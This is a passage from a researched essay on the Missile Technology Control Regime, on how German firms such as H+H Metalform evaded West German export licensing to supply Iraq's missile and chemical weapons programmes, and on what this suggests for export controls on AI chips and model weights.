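# The Missile Technology Control Regime, Iraq's German suppliers, and whether voluntary export regimes can govern AI chips and model weights

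## Export control regimes, Iraq's weapons programmes and the AI goods in question

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among 35 states to restrict exports of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction, and of the parts, machines and know-how for building them. The G7 governments, including West Germany's, founded it in April 1987. German firms were then among the main suppliers of Iraq's missile programme, and they made some of their sales after the MTCR was founded. Other German firms helped equip Iraq's chemical weapons plant near Samarra, a trade the MTCR never covered. Keith Payne's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, a 1998 working paper for a US commission on missile threats, cited an estimate that more than 65 German companies took part in the missile programme alone.

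Governments now also restrict trade in the processors that train and run artificial intelligence, and they have considered restricting trade in model weights, the files that hold a finished AI model. If supplier states want common rules for these goods, the voluntary regime is the available template. It therefore matters whether the failure in Iraq was due to this type of regime or to the circumstances around it.

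An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. It applies to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguish export controls from sanctions. Controls traditionally apply to all buyers and serve a shared security aim, whereas sanctions target one state or firm to change its behaviour. Writing in 2026, they complain that Washington and Beijing have blurred this distinction by using controls as leverage in trade disputes. An export control regime is an informal group of supplier states that agree on lists and guidelines, which each state then applies through its own law. The four regimes are the Nuclear Suppliers Group of 1975, the Australia Group of 1985, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) of 1987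 and the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996.

### From control list to courtroom

A company that receives a foreign order for gyroscopes accurate enough to steer a rocket first has to check its government's control list, which describes goods by technical specification. If the gyroscope matches a description on the list, the company needs a licence to export it. Members of a regime negotiate the list together, but it binds exporters only once a national government (or, for dual-use goods in the European Union, the EU) writes it into law.

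The exporter then applies to a licensing office. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use goods, and the State Department licenses military ones. West Germany's office in the 1980s was the BAW, which the German government replaced in 1992 with a Federal Export Office, now known as BAFA. France in the 1990s gave most of the authority to a commission of five ministries, although Payne noted that the Defence Ministry's armaments directorate, whose historical job was to promote arms exports, had considerable power in practice.

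The application usually comes with an end-use statement, in which the buyer or the exporter declares what the goods are for. A dishonest buyer can easily sign a false one. Officials can compare the statement with intelligence or the buyer's earlier orders, or inspect the goods in person, and the US State and Commerce Departments do monitor how foreign buyers use some exports. But an office short of staff has to take most statements on trust. For the most sensitive goods, the exporting government also asks the buyer's government for assurances.

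The US Department of Commerce reviews missile-related applications case by case and refuses a licence if it concludes that the export would make a "material contribution" to the spread of missiles. At the border, customs officers compare shipments with their papers. They can readily catch a missing licence but would struggle to catch a false end use, because a lathe looks the same whether it is going to a tractor factory or a missile factory.

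Investigators handle suspicions that arise later from a tip, an audit or a foreign intelligence service. Germany's customs service has a criminal office for this work. Prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges, and a court applies national law. Some of that law is old. Payne found that British controls rested on a 1939 statute and French controls on two decrees of similar age.

A regime covers little of the export control process. Its members agree on a list of controlled items and on what licensing officers should consider, and they tell each other which licences they have refused. The MTCR does not make licensing decisions as a group. Each member processes applications, checks end uses, searches shipments, investigates and prosecutes, and funds this work from its own budget.

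A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted goods when the buyer intends them for a weapons programme. The MTCR's 1987 terms did not require a licence for a machine that fell slightly short of the listed description, whoever was buying it. President George H. W. Bush announced an American catch-all control on 13 December 1990, but MTCR members made such controls mandatory for all members only in 2003.

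### What seven governments agreed in 1987

President Reagan announced the MTCR on 16 April 1987, after several years of talks with Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom (White House text, Reagan Library, 1987). As a commercial reason for acting together, the White House said that common guidelines and a common list would keep members from losing business to one another. That works only if members enforce the list about equally, and the agreement had no means of ensuring that they did.

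The US government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), a fact sheet released that morning, contains the guidelines and a summary of the annex, which is the control list. Category I of the annex covers complete rockets, including space launchers, and unmanned aircraft able to carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. It also covers their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines, guidance sets, re-entry vehicles and the mechanisms that arm and fire a warhead. Governments accepted "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items. They could approve a sale on rare occasions, but only if the buyer's government gave binding undertakings and the exporting government took responsibility for keeping the item to its stated use. They ruled out all exports of factories for making Category I goods "until further notice".

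Category II is a longer list that covers propellants, structural materials, flight instruments, missile computers, test equipment, software and launch-support gear. These items carried no presumption of denial, so governments had the most discretion over the kind of goods that ordinary engineering companies sell. Officials were to judge each case by the nuclear proliferation risk, the buyer's missile and space ambitions, the item's significance for a nuclear delivery system, the likely end use and any relevant international agreements. However, where an item could contribute to a nuclear delivery system, the exporting government also had to obtain assurances from the buyer's government against modification, copying and resale.

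The 1987 text addressed only nuclear weapons, but Iraq's usable weapons of mass destruction were chemical. A rocket above the threshold fell into Category I whatever its warhead, but officials weighing a Category II sale had to judge it by its relevance to nuclear delivery. According to the MTCR, its members extended the regime to chemical and biological delivery in 1992. They issued revised guidelines in January 1993. The later text, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, applies the presumption of denial to Category I goods "regardless of their purpose", a phrase that is not in the 1987 version.

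The regime also had a loophole for know-how. Members promised to examine design and production technology as closely as hardware, but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". A state whose law did not cover engineers working abroad could therefore keep this promise without stopping any of them.

The threshold is less precise than it looks, because a missile with a lighter payload flies further. Payne describes the Apache, a French cruise missile that French officials said fell outside the regime because its export version flew 140 km with 520 kg of submunitions. A buyer could increase the range by cutting the payload, or exceed 300 km by launching from high enough. In 1998 France intended to sell the missile to the United Arab Emirates over American objections.

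Under the 1987 guidelines, no authority above the exporting state settles such a dispute. The American text reserves each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the US government. The MTCR's members describe the regime as a political understanding without legally binding obligations. It has no provisions for verification or compliance and no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry distributes its papers. Payne called the arrangement "non-binding, self-enforcing", where "self-enforcing" means that each member polices its own exporters. France helped to found the regime in April 1987 but did not put it into force in French law until 10 November 1990.

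Members do consult one another. The 1987 text commits them to exchange information "as necessary and appropriate", and under a later "no-undercut" policy a member consults before selling an item that another has refused to sell. Consultation can stop a sale. In 1989 the United States objected when the French launch company Arianespace proposed to sell Viking rocket motors to Brazil. The French argued that the motors were for a space launcher and that safeguards would be adequate, but Arianespace eventually withdrew the offer under American pressure. Other governments knew about this proposed sale by a prominent company, but consultation is much less useful against a sale that nobody has reported.

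The MTCR has grown from seven members to 35. Most of Western Europe joined between 1990 and 1992, Russia in 1995, and India, the latest, in 2016. China is not a member, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. Every decision, including the admission of new members, needs consensus, and nine EU states are still waiting to join. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reported in July 2026 that the members had held no plenary meeting in 2025 because they could not agree on the chairmanship. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook found that the export control regimes could still make incremental updates to their control lists.

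Despite all the amendments, each member of the regime still decides for itself how to apply the rules. From 2017 the United States proposed looser rules for certain drones, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) recounts. In July 2020, acting alone and without needing anyone's permission, it announced that it would treat some Category I drones, those unable to exceed 800 km/h, as Category II.

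### The Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Australia Group, which deals with goods for chemical and biological weapons, was formed because of Iraq. Early in 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. According to the Australia Group's *History*, Iraq had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several governments began to license exports of certain chemicals that April, as the group's *Background Paper* records, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985.

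The Australia Group first controlled chemicals that a state can use to make weapons. It added manufacturing equipment to its lists later, and that order matters for the Samarra plant. Its members are now 42 countries and the EU, but not Russia. It closely resembles the MTCR on enforcement. The chair's statement from the June 2026 plenary repeated that participants keep "sovereign control over their licensing and enforcement measures" (Australia Group, 2026).

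The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods. Its list has separate categories for electronics and computers, which makes it the natural regime for controlling AI chips. It replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM members could block each other's exports. They dissolved the committee in March 1994, and Wassenaar, which began work in 1996, gives its members no veto over individual sales. The Arrangement's *About Us* page describes each transfer as the "sole responsibility" of the state concerned. Its 42 members, which do not include China, report arms transfers and certain dual-use sales and refusals every six months, and they maintain a small secretariat in Vienna. They decide by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block new entries on the list.

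### Iraq's programmes and the rules of the day

Iraq's missile programme began with purchases. From 1974 the Soviet Union sold Iraq 819 Scud-B missiles and 11 mobile launchers, according to *Iraq Missile Overview*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The Scud-B's 300 km range was a serious handicap when Iraq went to war with Iran in 1980, because Tehran lay about twice that distance from the border. Unmodified Iranian Scuds, however, could hit Baghdad.

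Iraqi technicians solved the problem crudely by cutting the fuel and oxidiser tanks in half, inserting an extra section into each and lightening the payload. The resulting missile, the Al-Hussein, reached 650 km but often broke up on re-entry. According to the Washington Institute, the Iraqis started with almost no experience of liquid-fuelled missiles and were making three Al-Husseins a day by April 1988. Payne judged German help critical to the conversion. The best-documented case of that help is the German machine maker H+H.

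In 1985 Iraq joined Argentina and Egypt in a more ambitious project to develop a two-stage solid-fuel missile with a range of 1,000 km, which Iraq called the BADR-2000 and Argentina the Condor II. Iraq paid, Argentina was to design the missile, and Western companies, mainly German and Italian, helped with procurement. The partners fell out, and by 1989 Iraq had spent at least $400 million but still could not build the production facilities.

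Alongside its missile programme, Iraq ran a chemical weapons programme that produced more than 3,857 tons of chemical warfare agents between 1981 and 1991. The Al-Hussein was the only Iraqi missile for which Iraq prepared chemical and biological warheads.

| Date | Missiles | Chemical weapons | Export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–83 | War with Iran begins; Iraq's Scuds cannot reach Tehran | Large-scale programme starts in 1981, with mustard agent | No supplier regime for missiles or for chemical weapons materials |
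| 1984 | Soviet Scud supplies continue | First nerve agents, tabun and sarin; UN team confirms that Iraq has used chemical weapons | April: several governments begin to license certain chemicals |
| 1985 | BADR-2000 project begins | Production continues | June: first Australia Group meeting |
| 1987 | Basic design of the Al-Hussein proves workable | Production continues | 16 April: MTCR begins with seven members, for nuclear-capable missiles only |
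| 1988 | Al-Hussein in service; missile attacks kill about 2,000 Iranians | Iraq has made VX, another nerve agent | MTCR and Australia Group both operate, through national law |
| 1990 | Arsenal in place at the invasion of Kuwait | Arsenal in place | 10 November: MTCR takes effect in French law. 13 December: US catch-all announced |
| 1991 | Iraq fires about 93 missiles in the Gulf War | June: first UN chemical weapons inspection | 3 April: Security Council bans Iraqi ballistic missiles with ranges over 150 km and creates an inspectorate |

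The Missile Technology Control Regime began when Iraq's missile conversion work was already well under way, although Iraq still had much to build and buy. Export controls on chemicals began three years earlier, but Iraq already had its first production lines by then.

The last row differs from the others because Resolution 687 placed binding duties on Iraq, the buyer, after it had lost a war. Inspectors could arrive without notice, enter undeclared sites, interview staff and copy records. The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), by UNMOVIC, the UN body that inherited the work, notes that in 1991 no international system of on-site inspection existed for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. There was still none for missiles in 2006. No comparable body had ever had the right to inspect the exporting firms or to check how a member government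 handled their export applications.

### AI chips and model weights

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers together with a program that does arithmetic on them. An AI chip is a processor that does huge amounts of this arithmetic in parallel. Export controls cover chips powerful enough to train or run the most advanced models. Developers train these models on many thousands of chips wired together in data centres. Because the chips are physical goods that companies make, sell and ship, customs officers can in principle inspect them.

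Model weights are numbers that start out more or less random and are adjusted repeatedly during training until the model's output improves. Anyone who obtains the file of finished weights, along with the code and enough chips to run it, has a working model without the expense of training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Sending it abroad over a network is an intangible transfer, an export in which no physical goods cross a border.

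AI chips and model weights are both dual-use. The same chips, and many of the same models, can serve a hospital, a search engine or a weapons laboratory. According to SIPRI, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors since 2018 to keep American technology from improving China's military and to preserve the US technological lead. Under President Biden, these rules often went beyond anything the export control regimes had agreed. Controlling chips gives governments a reason to control weights too, because a buyer who cannot get the chips to train a model might still get the trained model. Governments also worry that criminals or hostile states could strip the safeguards from a copy and misuse it.

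These goods fit the MTCR's categories only loosely, and none of the accounts of Iraq cited here makes the comparison. Chips resemble Category II equipment, which is useful in many factories and suspicious only in some. Weights are more like a finished system that can be transferred as easily as know-how, a combination the drafters of 1987 did not have to deal with. The comparison is loose because a missile needs a production line that inspectors can photograph, and because chips lose value within a few years as better ones appear.

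The comparison is more useful when split into two questions. The first is whether controls failed in the Iraqi case because of the regime's terms, the national laws meant to implement them, or officials' unwillingness to use those laws against their own exporters. The second is whether controls on AI chips and model weights have the same weakness today.

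## How a German machine maker supplied Iraq's missile programme

H+H Metalform was a small machine-tool company in Drensteinfurt, Westphalia. Its owners stood trial for their exports to Iraq, and because the judges examined the licensing office as well as the firm, the case shows unusually clearly how sensitive goods left West Germany. *H+H Metalform*, a case study on exportcontrols.info by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a non-proliferation research group in Washington, reconstructs the case from trial evidence and interviews. ISIS also published a lecture by Michael Rietz, who defended one of the owners. He and the case study agree on most events and differ mainly over how much his client knew.

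### Flow-forming

Flow-forming lengthens a metal tube and thins its wall without cutting any metal away. The operator slides a short, thick-walled blank over a mandrel, a core with the shape of the finished tube's inside, then clamps it and spins it. Rollers press on the outside, and the metal under each one yields and flows along the mandrel. Long tubes are formed with three rollers set 120 degrees apart. The finished tube is a light, precise cylinder that can hold high pressure.

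Rietz (2001) explains in *German Companies, Deliveries to Areas of Tension* that flow-formed cylinders suit the combustion chambers of liquid-fuelled missiles such as the Scud because they are light and withstand extreme pressure and heat. A lighter engine lets the missile carry more fuel or payload. Flow-forming also makes bodies for short-range rockets and steel rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The machines are dual-use because they can also make gas bottles, brake cylinders and pressure cookers.

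Dietrich Hinze founded the company in 1983 to build a vertical version of the machine, which he expected to produce rounder tubes than the usual horizontal one. Peter Hütten joined him in 1985 and became an equal partner. Both had spent years at Leifeld, an older manufacturer nearby, selling flow-forming equipment to arms factories around the world, and they took their contacts with them. Before Iraq became a customer, H+H had sold machines to Brazil, the Soviet Union and Taiwan, but those sales were small by comparison.

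### The contract and the secret shareholder

In April 1987, the month seven governments announced the MTCR, a company in Krefeld encouraged H+H to bid for an Iraqi order. The order came through Meed International, a British firm controlled by an Iraqi front company, Al Arabi. The customer was Nassr, a state arms manufacturer at Taji, near Baghdad, which wanted to equip a factory for artillery rockets and grenades for about 80 million Deutschmarks (DM). The parties negotiated in Monza and then in Bonn, partly at the Iraqi embassy.

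On 9 July 1987 H+H signed a 27 million DM contract for nine flow-forming machines and ancillary equipment. Two other German firms that Hinze and Hütten had brought into the deal sold Nassr machine tools for another 35 million DM, and the pair collected commissions on both sales. According to Albright's *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2001), H+H had seven people and its sales for all of 1984 were about 1 million DM. Albright describes the July contract as one for Iraq's ballistic missiles, but the case study, which follows the trial evidence more closely, assigns it to the artillery plant and dates the first ballistic missile orders to that autumn. The difference matters for the MTCR because the artillery had diameters of 122 to 262 mm and was far below the regime's threshold for range and payload.

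H+H could not afford to build the machines, and the German banks refused to lend because the company had too little collateral. Hinze told Safa Al Habobi, who ran Iraqi procurement in Europe, that he would have to turn the order down. Habobi replied that H+H had underbid Leifeld by 12 million DM and asked how much money Hinze needed. Hinze said 5 million. After a quick audit, Habobi offered 5.5 million DM for ten years in return for half the company and half its profits.

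Formally, this was a sale of shares. Each owner held 25,000 DM of the firm's capital and sold half of that to Al Arabi for 2.75 million DM, 220 times its face value. Hinze and Hütten then held the shares in trust for Iraq, and everyone involved agreed to keep the arrangement secret. The money arrived five days later. Iraq soon reduced the principal to 3 million DM, so H+H had made 2.5 million DM before it built anything.

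Sources disagree about how much Iraq interfered after that. Hinze described his partners as correct businessmen who turned up once a year to express their trust in the management, and Albright repeats this as fact. According to the trial evidence, however, Habobi received quarterly reports and directed company policy at board meetings, often in London, while an Iraqi named Naseer worked inside the firm. The trial evidence deserves more weight because Hinze had good reason to play down the connection. In 1991 he and Hütten were still insisting that they alone owned the company. The German authorities learned otherwise only in about 1992, when a prosecutor obtained the notarised record that dissolved the trust.

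Throughout the Iraqi trade, the BAW was taking end-use statements from a German exporter half owned by its own customer. Such statements are even less reliable than usual when the exporter depends on the buyer for its survival.

### What H+H put on its applications

Nassr had to supply drawings of the parts it wanted, because each machine needs tooling for a particular shape. The judges concluded that Hinze and Hütten could recognise the parts, since the drawings were military in character and showed items both men knew well. They also accepted that the Iraqis had never discussed the real use aloud.

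The civilian pretence could be quite open. An internal H+H memorandum dated 25 September 1987 summarises a visit by Dr Modher, a leader of the Iraqi missile programme, who began the meeting by talking about milk separators. H+H recommended a nearby company that made the components. Modher laughed, said that he knew the company and had decided not to contact it, and added that his people could already make separator and cheese-factory equipment themselves.

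In October and November H+H signed its first two contracts for ballistic missile equipment, together worth over 3 million DM. They covered a flow-forming machine, a press and the tooling for both, which Iraq could use to make Scud components that had been difficult to produce. H+H told the BAW in October that the flow-forming machine was for "milk and oil separator parts". Later that month the BAW returned the application, stamped to show that the export needed no licence under the regulations in force. German officials called this a "zero declaration", after the zero they entered in a key box on the form. The BAW would have refused the export if H+H had mentioned missiles.

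Over three years H+H filed about 20 applications, all of them giving a strictly civilian use. The case study describes several:

| Goods | Use declared to the BAW | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-forming machine, 1987 | Parts for milk and oil separators | Scud components |
| Press, with its tooling left off the application, 1987 | Deep-drawn parts of rust-proof steel | Scud components |
| Equipment, tooling and sample parts worth 2.3 million DM, 1988 | Civilian oil separators | Intake tubes, valves and fasteners for missiles |
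| Several hundred fasteners, 1990 | Fasteners for oil and milk separators | Mounting the platform for a Scud's controls |
| Several hundred components | Fish processing and luxury food containers | The Al Abid, a planned three-stage missile |

The BAW answered at least the first three with zero declarations. For the 1988 order, a senior H+H manager also assured officials that Nassr was comparable to a large civilian company.

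The judges concluded that the two men knew by the end of 1987 or early 1988 that they were supplying a missile programme. Rietz describes the verdict more mildly in the ISIS lecture, saying the court could not prove that Hinze actually knew about the missile projects and held only that a man of his experience should have recognised a military use. Hinze first pleaded not guilty, but in December 1993, still in custody, he accepted a deal that Rietz had negotiated and told the court that the contracts had shown signs of a military use from the beginning. His confession is not the best evidence, because he made it in return for release, but the drawings and the September memorandum support it.

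Iraq needed the German engineers almost as much as the machines. When Modher telephoned to report a broken machine, Hinze found that the Iraqis were using a slightly different metal and had not realised they had to adjust the settings. H+H staff warned that sand would ruin the equipment, but the Iraqis opened the workshop windows anyway. According to Rietz, Hinze gave more serious help with the Scud's combustion chamber, which has a double wall with a cooling gap of only 2 mm. The Iraqis could not make it accurately enough, so Hinze devised design changes that Iraqi engineers tested and used in a modified missile.

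By August 1990 H+H had received about 48 million DM from Iraq for machines and components, and its owners had received about another 16 million DM in commissions. Foreign sales made up about 90 per cent of the company's business, and Iraq accounted for about 60 per cent of those sales. Hinze and Hütten ignored the public warnings about Iraqi missiles that appeared from 1989. The court surmised that they already knew their company could not survive without Iraq.

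### What customs officers could see

A customs officer who inspected one of these shipments would have found a flow-forming machine, correctly described and on its way to the customer named in the papers. The false statement was about the tubes that someone in Iraq would make with the machine months later, so inspecting the shipment could not have exposed it.

The procedure also gave officers little reason to look further. The *Aufhebbare Erste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (1987), an ordinance of the West German federal government (Bundesregierung), set out the steps that December. The exporter presented each consignment and a written declaration to a customs office at the place of dispatch. At the border he handed in the declaration and had to show the goods only if an officer asked. A main customs office could also let an exporter cover a month of similar shipments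 to one country with a single declaration. These rules were sensible for a country that depended on exports, and they left the judgment about end use to the licensing office. An officer who became suspicious of an H+H machine would have learned that the BAW had already decided it needed no licence.

Customs did catch H+H once, by luck. In mid-August 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, German officials seized a consignment for Nassr in the Iraqi Airways storage area at Frankfurt airport. An H+H employee had mistakenly packed technical literature for a space programme with aluminium parts declared as civilian. The literature made the officials suspect the parts, which led to the investigation that ended in court.

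Another supplier apparently exported most of its goods without applying to the BAW for licences. The Augsburg District Attorney's Office's *Bill of Indictment* accuses Anton Eyerle, a manufacturer in Kaufbeuren, and two colleagues of exporting military goods worth nearly 30 million DM to Iraq without licences. They allegedly sent parts for the Scud's detonation system in 24 deliveries between June 1989 and July 1990, and further Scud components in another 21. Many were ordinary-looking parts such as pressure switches, relays, springs and plugs. The defendants did apply for a licence for one item, a computer system for making circuit boards, but according to the prosecutors they shipped it anyway once they realised they would not get one. An indictment is only one side's account, but Rietz lists Eyerle among the few suppliers who received appreciable prison sentences. Customs was unlikely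 to stop a firm's exports whether it used false papers or none.

### Five applications a day

The BAW was responsible for checking the exporter's account, but it had little time for each application. exportcontrols.info's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of National Export Control Regulations and Laws* reports, citing Rietz, that about 85 employees processed 100,000 applications in 1988. That is roughly 1,180 per employee per year, or five every working day. Even if all 85 did nothing but assess applications, each application could have had only about an hour and a half of one person's time. In his ISIS lecture, Rietz quotes different figures from the verdict, 70 staff and 80,000 applications, which give almost the same load. A few years later, after Germany had reformed its controls, a staff four times as large handled 25,000 applications, or about 74 each.

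Nobody at the BAW had expertise in missiles. Officials relied on what the applicant told them, which was typically what the foreign buyer had told the applicant. They checked none of the facts and did not compare files with each other. According to Rietz, the judges noted that a comparison would have turned up H+H's earlier exports of the same kind of machine to Brazil, which had been openly declared as military.

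The office also missed a pattern in its own records. From 1986, applications to export military goods to Iraq fell sharply, although Iraq was at war until 1988 and was still buying enormous quantities of other German goods. An attentive official might have wondered whether exporters had changed how they described their goods. The office barely changed its approval practice, although by 1987 the German authorities were also learning from the press and intelligence services that Iraq was developing its own missiles. A BAW representative attended the 1989 Baghdad air fair where Iraq advertised the missiles, though he was there for other reasons.

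Staff shortages could explain the failures described so far, but not other conduct the court heard about. Officials told Hinze and Hütten that they did not need "their own CIA" to check a customer's statements. They also pointed out that the company could split an order into several applications, each for a harmless-looking piece, even where the law required a single assessment. When Hinze once raised doubts about an item's end use, an official asked whether he knew anything definite. Hinze said no, and the official told him that the export would be approved.

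H+H's record with the BAW improved markedly after it hired Guenter Welzien, who had retired from the office in 1985 and become a consultant. When a strict official was holding up one export, Welzien recommended taking the matter to the official's stand-in while the official was away at a spa. The stand-in believed that export officials should never see themselves as "preventers of exports".

The BAW's handling of a Soviet order best shows what the office was like. In August 1985 it refused H+H a licence for a flow-forming machine. The company appealed, lost, and withdrew the application on the pretext that the customer had changed the order. About a week later it applied again for an equally capable machine, but the power rating on the form was now low enough that no licence was needed. The BAW apparently did not notice this and issued one anyway, then wrote a year later to say that it had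 been unnecessary. The office had already refused the customer once and had both applications in its files within weeks of each other. More staff might have helped, but only if someone had wanted to compare the two.

H+H had split orders before. In 1986 it agreed to sell a machine to a Taiwanese military research institute. Hinze later said the machine was for making the bodies of short-range rockets. The two sides avoided a public tender because publicity would have caused trouble with the export licence. They agreed on one order for a machine to make gas bottles and brake cylinders, and planned a second for the special steel blanks and the mandrel that would have revealed the machine's purpose.

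The court in Münster accepted that the two men had grounds for thinking that the government would turn a "blind eye" as long as they declared a civilian use and kept the files clean. It did not find that the BAW knew where H+H's goods were really going. According to Rietz, the judges thought it possible that economic reasons made officials unwilling to look closely. The court treated the office's laxity as a mitigating circumstance, along with the men's guilty pleas and lack of previous convictions.

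In 1994 Hinze received two years and ten months in prison and Hütten two years and six months. The maximum sentence was three years, and both men served less than two. Courts remained lenient towards this trade. In 1999 a court in Mannheim gave suspended sentences to managers of Neue Magdeburger, one of the two firms that H+H had brought into the July 1987 deal. The court reasoned that it had to judge them by the attitudes of the late 1980s, when the West regarded Iran as the danger in the region and Iraq as a source of stability.

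### Which rules the sales broke

The convictions show that West German law already covered missile parts, whatever the MTCR required. The Augsburg prosecutors classified Scud components under the arms section of the national export list, along with equipment specially built for making munitions, and both needed a licence. H+H called its Scud fasteners parts for a milk separator, but they still needed a licence.

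The flow-forming machines are harder to classify. West German law did not define a machine "specially designed" for making weapons. H+H and its consultants argued that if a machine could conceivably do civilian work, it was merely dual-use, a category that exporters could often ship without a licence. Rietz maintains in the ISIS lecture that flow-forming machines had always been on the German dual-use list, and that Iraq could get one only if officials could exclude a military use. This is hard to reconcile with the BAW's stamp of October 1987. The Soviet episode suggests that the list may have covered only machines above a certain power, which would explain the discrepancy, but that is an inference from a single case.

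It is uncertain whether the MTCR covered the machines in 1987. The summary that Washington published that year lists broad classes of goods and does not show whether they included this machine tool. A January 1993 summary, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation, includes "specially designed" production equipment for major missile subsystems in Category I, and the current annex (2024) lists flow-forming machines in Category II, as item 3.B.3. Neither proves what the 1987 list contained. Even if the machines were already in Category II when H+H sold them, member governments only had to judge each sale on its merits. The July 1987 contract was for an artillery plant and would have been fairly easy to approve under guidelines that dealt with nuclear delivery.

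It is also unclear when the MTCR's list entered German law. The aims of the December 1987 ordinance included making it harder to evade controls on weapons parts, but did not mention missile technology. The Bundesregierung's *Höhenforschungs-Raketen und Träger-Technologie-Regime* (1989), a written answer to opposition members of parliament, states that the government had added the regime's items to the national lists wherever they were missing. It gives no date, but by August 1989 all of the items needed a licence. The government also said it had been deciding applications in line with the regime since 1987. The list could therefore have become binding on exporters at any time over a little more than two years, during which H+H signed its main contracts.

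H+H could not breach the MTCR, which applied only to governments, but its owners broke German law by lying about what their goods were for. West Germany fell short of the regime over the machines only if they were on the 1987 list. If they were, the BAW gave them none of the scrutiny required under the guidelines, because a zero declaration ended the matter before anyone considered Iraq's missile ambitions. Eyerle's fuze parts are a clearer case. The regime's Category I included the mechanisms that arm and fire a large missile's warhead, the Scud-B was such a missile, and German law required a licence for the parts. The international and German rules were both adequate, but the parts got through because nobody noticed them.

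In the same answer, the government said it had briefed the aerospace industry's association, the leading firms and the big research centres in detail. Those briefings would have reached a company like Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB), the country's main aerospace group. The government did not mention machine-tool makers. The members of parliament complained that Bonn had still not published the regime's text more than two years after adopting it.

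Until August 1990, West German law restricted the transfer of some kinds of technical knowledge but not others, so an engineer could have given at least some help to a foreign missile project without breaking any export rule. The Bundesregierung's *Aufhebbare Achte Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (1990) then required Germans to obtain a licence for any service to such a project, with exceptions for close allies and the European Space Agency. The government explained that German technicians had been working on missiles in Egypt, Argentina and Iraq. It published the rule on 10 August, eight days after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

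### Other firms, Saad 16 and Condor II

H+H was one of many suppliers. Payne cites an estimate that over 65 German companies took part in Iraq's missile programme. The estimate comes from a technical report that a contractor wrote for the US Defense Nuclear Agency in January 1993, and it does not establish how many of the companies broke the law or how many sales came after April 1987. Rietz claims that more than 70 per cent of the sensitive deliveries for Iraqi weapons technology came from Germany, but he does not show the basis for that figure. He is better placed to judge the legal outcome, and reports that prosecutors or courts dropped most of the cases and that only a few ended in appreciable prison terms. Besides the Eyerle and H+H cases, those few involved turbopumps from Thyssen, gyrocompasses from Plath and a test stand, all for Scuds.

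The largest companies usually kept some distance from the weapons. Shortly after the invasion of Kuwait, the political scientist Jochen Hippler wrote in MERIP, a magazine on the Middle East, that small, obscure firms carried out the more flagrant business. Some belonged to former MBB employees who had left with the company's contacts and technology. Hippler relied heavily on German press reports, so his account is less reliable than one based on a trial.

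His main example is Saad 16, a military research complex near Mosul that officially belonged to the city's university. It had development facilities for missiles and chemical weapons, along with wind tunnels, an electronics laboratory and underground firing ranges. Gildemeister Projecta, an engineering firm in Bielefeld, was the main contractor, and MBB supplied most of the technology. Such a site is in some ways more valuable than a shipment of parts, because it lets a country test its own designs. It is also easier to disguise, since universities have wind tunnels and electronics laboratories too.

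By August 1989 prosecutors in Bielefeld were investigating whether someone had delivered test installations to Saad 16 without a licence. The government listed this as one of three criminal inquiries into missile technology that it knew of; the others concerned Libya and the Condor II. H+H was not on the list, although it had been supplying Iraq for two years.

The Condor II, a two-stage missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together, drew on a wider group of suppliers, and Payne judged technology from Germany, Italy and Austria crucial to it. Officials of SNIA BPD, a subsidiary of the Italian carmaker Fiat, sent electronic components to the project through front companies. Austria was not yet an MTCR member, so the regime could not have stopped supplies from Austria even if Germany and Italy had enforced it perfectly.

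In 1985 West Germany's national aerospace research establishment ran two wind-tunnel tests on a model of the missile for a German company. The government reported the tests to parliament in 1989, saying that the establishment had simply sold a service and that the model was of an Argentine launch vehicle. The tests took place two years before the MTCR, and the government did not suggest that they had broken any rule. But a state laboratory had known about the rocket, and about a German firm's interest in it, long before prosecutors in Munich opened their inquiry into deliveries to Argentina and Egypt.

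The three partners never produced a working missile. In May 1991 the *New York Times* reported a struggle over the Condor II between Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, and his air force. Menem prevailed, and his government cancelled the missile that year.

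## How German firms equipped Iraq's chemical weapons plant

The BAW never examined H+H's machines closely, but West German officials did investigate exports to Iraq's chemical weapons complex near Samarra. From late February 1984, government auditors, assisted by a BAW chemist, went through the books of Karl Kolb, a company that had been supplying the site for years. They concluded that Kolb had broken no law, and they were probably right, because the law did not yet require a licence for this kind of equipment. The government tightened the law that August, but Kolb's affiliate challenged the new rule in court and won. Meanwhile, Water Engineering Trading (WET), a small Hamburg trading company, shipped its goods without applying for licences.

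### What Kolb and Pilot Plant sold

The customer was Iraq's State Enterprise for Pesticide Production. In *The trail to Samarra*, a Christian Science Monitor investigation from late 1988, US intelligence sources described it as a front for the military. Pesticide production was a good cover because the nerve agents tabun and sarin belong to the same chemical family as many insecticides, and a factory can make either with similar vessels, pipes and instruments. The accused companies mainly argued that their equipment was for pesticides to protect Iraq's date harvest, according to Nicola's *Tod in der Luft*, an article for the German armed forces' research centre on military history.

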